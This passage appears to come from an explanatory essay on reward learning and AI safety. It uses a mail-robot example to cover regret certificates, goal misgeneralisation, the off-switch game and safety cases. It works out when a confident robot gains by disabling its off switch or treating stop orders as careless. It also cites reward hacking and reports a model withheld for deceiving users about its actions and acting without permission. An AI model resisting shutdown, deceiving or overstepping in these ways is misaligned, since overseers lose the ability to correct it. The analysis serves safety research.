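Accuracy is a poor guide to the speed of training too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training on a more accurate reward model can raise the true reward much more slowly than training on a less accurate one, if the more accurate model's scores for the initial policy's outputs vary too little. In one case the paper analyses, the slower model orders every pair of outputs correctly, while the faster one is correct only on pairs that match one particular good output with a worse one. If that output is the best of 1,000, the faster model orders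 only 0.2% of pairs correctly. So the effect of training on the inferred reward cannot be predicted from accuracy alone, such as the 75% on new pairs that the toxicity audit reported.

### Rechecking a trained policy

After training, the evaluator has to recompute the regret for the new policy. She can't use the learned reward alone, because under that reward the robot in the last row scores within 0.01 points of the best possible score. She needs other plausible rewards that differ from it about the laboratory.

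A Bayesian reward model supplies them as samples from the belief. An ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained separately, is a cheaper substitute. Suppose an ensemble has 20 members, of which 19 give the laboratory route −2 and one gives it −30. The evaluator can combine them in several ways:

- The average score is −3.4, so a robot trained on the average still prefers the laboratory to the long route.
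- A 95% certificate of zero regret also passes the laboratory route, because exactly 95% of the members consider it the best option.
- The average over the worst 5% of members is −30, so a robot trained on this measure keeps to the long route.

The single dissenting member is useful only if the method gives weight to the tail, as BROIL does when λ is low.

An ensemble is only a partial remedy because its members usually learn from the same data. If the data contain no trip through the laboratory, the members' scores for it depend on their starting points and design, and all 20 may make the same mistake, which would leave the worst score at −2. The members' agreement would look like strong evidence to an evaluator who did not know how little data they had.

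Feedback on what the trained robot does is more reliable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed reward and a reference policy. It trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's runs and the reference policy's runs, and uses them to repair the reward. For the mail robot, this would mean asking the operator about the laboratory as soon as the robot started going there. If a reward with the laboratory penalty had a prior of 1% and the flawed reward had a prior of 99%, one preference for the long route would raise the probability of the reward with the penalty to 36%, and a second would raise it to 97%.

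The paper proves that the method's cumulative regret can match that of earlier work up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that the rules for how actions change the situation are known, that both policies could be optimal given the data so far, and that comparing them is nearly as informative as the best available comparison. The paper notes that in practice training may not find the optimal policy for the repaired reward.

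A repair also leads to more training, and the robot may then find another overrated route. The evaluator should therefore repeat the calculation for the version she intends to use, with feedback on that version's behaviour. The toxicity audit needed a similar step after its first inferred reward led to reward hacking.

### Accidental correlations in new places

A policy can also fail without further training if its surroundings change. Suppose that in the first building all the carpet lies in a hall where the robot's wheels echo loudly. An operator who sends the robot the long way may want to avoid the carpet or the noise. If a carpet square and a noisy square each carry a 3-point penalty, the short route scores −10 and the long route −6 under both explanations, so no number of choices in that building can show which one is right.

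In a second building the carpet is quiet, and the long route crosses two squares of noisy tile.

| What the operator minds | Short route | Long route | Regret of "always long" | Regret of "always short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | −10 | −6 | 0 | 4 |
| Noise | −4 | −12 | 8 | 0 |

With equal priors, each explanation still has 50% of the belief when the robot arrives. If the evaluator recomputes the regret for the new building, both certificates correctly fail, and a single choice there would show which explanation is right. A method that kept only one reward function might have picked carpet and given no warning. Even with a belief that includes both explanations, the evaluator has to notice that the second building separates features that the first one combined. This is easy with a floor plan, but hard when the features are unnamed numbers inside a neural network.

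The correlation can instead affect what the system learned to pursue. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that gives good results in training, then competently pursues it in new situations where it is the wrong goal. Suppose the mail desk stands beside a plant on 999 of 1,000 training floors. A robot that heads for the plant loses 8 points on the remaining floor, or 0.008 points on average across all the floors. Training that stops within 0.01 points of the best average could therefore produce this robot. In offices where half the plants stand away from the mail desk, it would lose an average of 4 points per trip.

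*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. When the proxy and the true goal call for different behavior in the new situations, training for the highest average reward permits a nearly optimal policy that follows the proxy, but training for the lowest worst-case regret rules out such a policy, even if training stops slightly short of the optimum. In the example, the plant-seeking robot has a regret of 8 on the worst floor, far above the tolerance of 0.01.

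The same difference applies to certificates. The one unusual floor barely affects Trinh and colleagues' average, but the robot would fail Brown and colleagues' test of ε-value alignment, provided the evaluator includes that floor. Random testing may easily miss it. A sample of 100 floors has only a 10% chance of containing a type of floor that occurs once in 1,000, and raising the chance to 95% takes 2,995 floors. Minimising the worst regret cannot help either if the desk and the plant, as goals, produce the same behaviour on every floor available to the tester.

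### Why an uncertain robot might accept being stopped

An operator may accept these risks because she expects to stop the robot if it does something wrong. Whether the robot has a reason to let her is the subject of a game analysed by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It moves first and has three options:

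1. It acts at once, bypassing the human.
2. It announces the action and waits, and the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
3. It switches itself off.

The robot's action is worth U to the human, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it.

Suppose builders have closed the long route for a day, so the mail robot can either take the short route or deliver nothing. Undelivered mail scores −8. Compared with delivering nothing, the short route is worth +4 if w = 0, +2 if w = 1 and −2 if w = 3. With equal priors, acting at once is worth an average of (4 + 2 − 2)/3 = 1.33. If the robot waits and the operator never makes mistakes, she stops it only when w = 3, so waiting is worth (4 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2. The robot therefore gains an average of 0.67 points by letting her decide whether to stop it.

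The gain from waiting depends on the connection between her decision and what she wants. If a power cut stopped the robot one time in three at random, waiting would be worth only 0.89, and the robot would do better to prevent the cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability both to the action being good for her and to its being bad.

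They contrast this with a proposal by Soares and colleagues to adjust a robot's utility function so that it does not resist the switch. At best, that adjustment makes the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off, whereas uncertainty gives it a positive reason to wait.

### When the belief tightens

The robot gains less by waiting as it becomes surer of what the operator wants. The table shows the mail robot's gain from waiting at several probabilities of w = 3, with the rest of the belief split equally between w = 0 and w = 1. The last column uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1, so the operator sometimes stops the robot when she should let it go ahead, or the reverse.

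| Probability of w = 3 | Gain if she never errs | Gain if she sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| 1% | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| 0% | 0 | −0.16 |

The gain shrinks to zero but does not become negative if the operator never errs. If the operator sometimes errs, the robot does better by disabling the switch once the probability that w = 3 falls below about 8%. A single earlier choice of the short route lowers that probability from 33% to 1.3%.

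This objection is usually called the "problem of fully updated deference", after the title of an article on the website Arbital that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites. Once the robot has learned everything it expects to learn from the human, her orders have no further value as information.

*The Off-Switch Game* contains the same result in its formulas. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

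$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\dot\pi(U)\big]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot act, π̇ is the rate at which this probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decision depends on U, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. If the human never errs and U has a mean of 1, the net gain is 0.40 when the standard deviation of U is 2, 0.083 when it is 1, and 0.004 when it is 0.5.

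Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of it. But a robot that is wrongly certain of what it should do would also deny an off switch to a competent adult.

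### When the candidates are wrong

Such false certainty can arise when the robot's candidates all omit something the operator cares about. In the earlier example, the operator with w = 3 also loses 8 points when the robot passes a meeting, but none of the candidates includes meetings, and all her feedback came from mornings without them. Suppose the long route has reopened and the robot is about to take it during a meeting.

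Under every candidate specification, the long route scores −6, which is 2 points better than delivering nothing. The robot calculates that waiting for approval would lower its expected score by 0.24 points, because it would treat any order to stop as a slip. The route actually scores −14, which is 6 points worse than delivering nothing. An operator who follows the Boltzmann model would stop the robot 99.8% of the time, so waiting would improve her expected score by almost 6 points.

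Repeating the order to stop doesn't change the robot's belief over w, because every candidate assigns the order the same probability, 11.9%. Ten orders in a row should happen only about once in 1.7 billion attempts, so the robot should take them as evidence that something is wrong with its model. But if it also infers β, it may conclude that the operator is careless. If the operator stopped it at random, the robot would lose a full point by waiting, so it would have even less reason to listen.

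The title of Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) refers to this kind of resistance to correction. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* also cites Carey's paper. The off-switch game is based on CIRL, the game defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effects of a wrong model to future work.

### Replies to the objections

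One reply is that the robot should be as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. But in their simulations, the robot was most valuable to its users when the width of its belief matched that of the correct Bayesian belief. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

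In the mail robot example, a designer could keep the probability of w = 3 from ever falling below 10%, so the robot would always have a small reason to wait. If the operator never minds the carpet much, she would lose about 0.16 points per trip to her occasional mistakes. This precaution would not help in the meeting example. The long route is worth +2 under all three candidates, so no distribution of belief over them gives the robot a reason to wait. That would require a candidate under which the operator might be right to object.

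A better reply is that the operator may know something about the situation that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot can know exactly what she values and still lack a fact that makes its plan disastrous. A robot that is certain of w = 0 may not know that someone has just spread wet glue on the carpet. If it allows for such facts, its belief about U stays wide even after its belief about w has narrowed, and her order remains informative. This protects her only to the extent that the robot's model includes the possibility that she has seen something it hasn't.

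The table for the mail robot also relies on one model of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics. The paper describes the normal belief and the Boltzmann pattern as typically unrealistic. Other patterns would move the 8% threshold but would not remove the problem, because a robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting and loses something whenever the human might err.

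The game leaves out another way the robot could disobey, because the off switch is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act.

Whether an operator can rely on a tight certificate after testing depends on who uses the belief behind it. A narrower belief doesn't change the robot's behavior if only an outside evaluator holds it. But if the robot chooses its actions by the same belief, the feedback that secures the certificate also removes the robot's reason to wait for her. In the example with the long route closed, she could certify with 95% confidence that the short route is better than no delivery once w = 3 had a probability of at most 5%. By then, the robot would already gain by disabling the switch.

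She should therefore keep a separately tested way of stopping the robot that does not depend on its calculations, such as cutting off a power supply it cannot reach. She should also have a person review each order to stop. The robot in the meeting example interprets ten such orders as carelessness, but a reviewer could see that they all came during meetings and add the missing candidate specification.

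### The certificate within a safety case

A decision to use the robot needs two separate claims, that it stays stoppable and that it does what the operator wants. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, and applies the idea to decisions about both developing and deploying systems.

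A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A regret certificate is direct evidence for only the first claim in this table.

| Claim | What the certificate contributes | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The policy does nearly as well as possible by the operator's intent in the tested situations | The bound itself | Checks on the candidate list, the feedback model and the sampling |
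| A shortfall of ε is acceptable | Nothing | A comparison with not using the system, and an account of who bears the loss |
| The version in use is the version tested | Nothing | Records of all later training, and a new calculation after each change |
| Use stays within the tested situations | A new bound for each new place, if someone can describe it | Monitoring for unfamiliar conditions |
| People can stop the system | Nothing, and a tight belief may weaken the robot's own reason to allow it | Tests of the switch, containment and monitoring |
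| What the operator wants is acceptable to others | Nothing | Legal and ethical review |

Suppose an evaluator has a 95% certificate. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the correct specification is missing from the candidates or that the feedback model is wrong, and a 5% chance that the system will be used outside the tested situations. Without further argument, she can claim only 80% confidence that the regret in use is within ε, because the three chances of error could add up to 20%.

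Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to adopt the format. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

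According to the Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Several of the measures address problems that a certificate would share:

- Agents and people review the training data, and graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, so that training doesn't reward them.
- Developers track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.
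- They use checkpoints from training to attack their own sandboxes and find gaps.
- They store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.
- A live monitor looks for misaligned actions and can pause a run automatically.

Like the separate switch that the mail robot's operator needs, the automatic pause works whether or not the model assigns any value to being stopped.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the guidelines' methods for measuring alignment: offline evaluations, backtesting, checks for gaming and awareness of evaluations, and worst-case stress tests. These measure how a model behaves, but a regret certificate also needs a belief about what the operators want. An evaluator could combine the two kinds of evidence by computing regret in the situations that a stress test supplies.

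OpenAI's decision not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shows that tests can inform a release decision without a belief over specifications. Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It also tended to push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. An evaluator can recognize both as faults without such a belief, but would find one useful for less clear-cut questions, such as how much delay users would accept in return for being asked more often.

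Mowshowitz thinks carrying out the whole list would be a large improvement, but doubts it would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, that it relies on enumerating risks, and an evaluator who lists candidate specifications faces the same difficulty. Mowshowitz would also count an attempt at misaligned behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. The same rule would suit a certificate, because a blocked attempt is evidence about what the system pursues, even though it causes no regret.

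The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. Two months later, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases as part of its process and that it relies on different safeguards at different stages. During research, it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on sandboxes without live internet access. As models gain broader access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. A certificate of alignment would therefore matter most at deployment, where situations are also most varied and the claim is hardest to support.

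OpenAI also warned in November that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The company proposed that the first limit on more powerful systems should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. In a safety case, reliable monitoring would be evidence that people can stop the system, and a regret certificate, however tight, could not replace that evidence.
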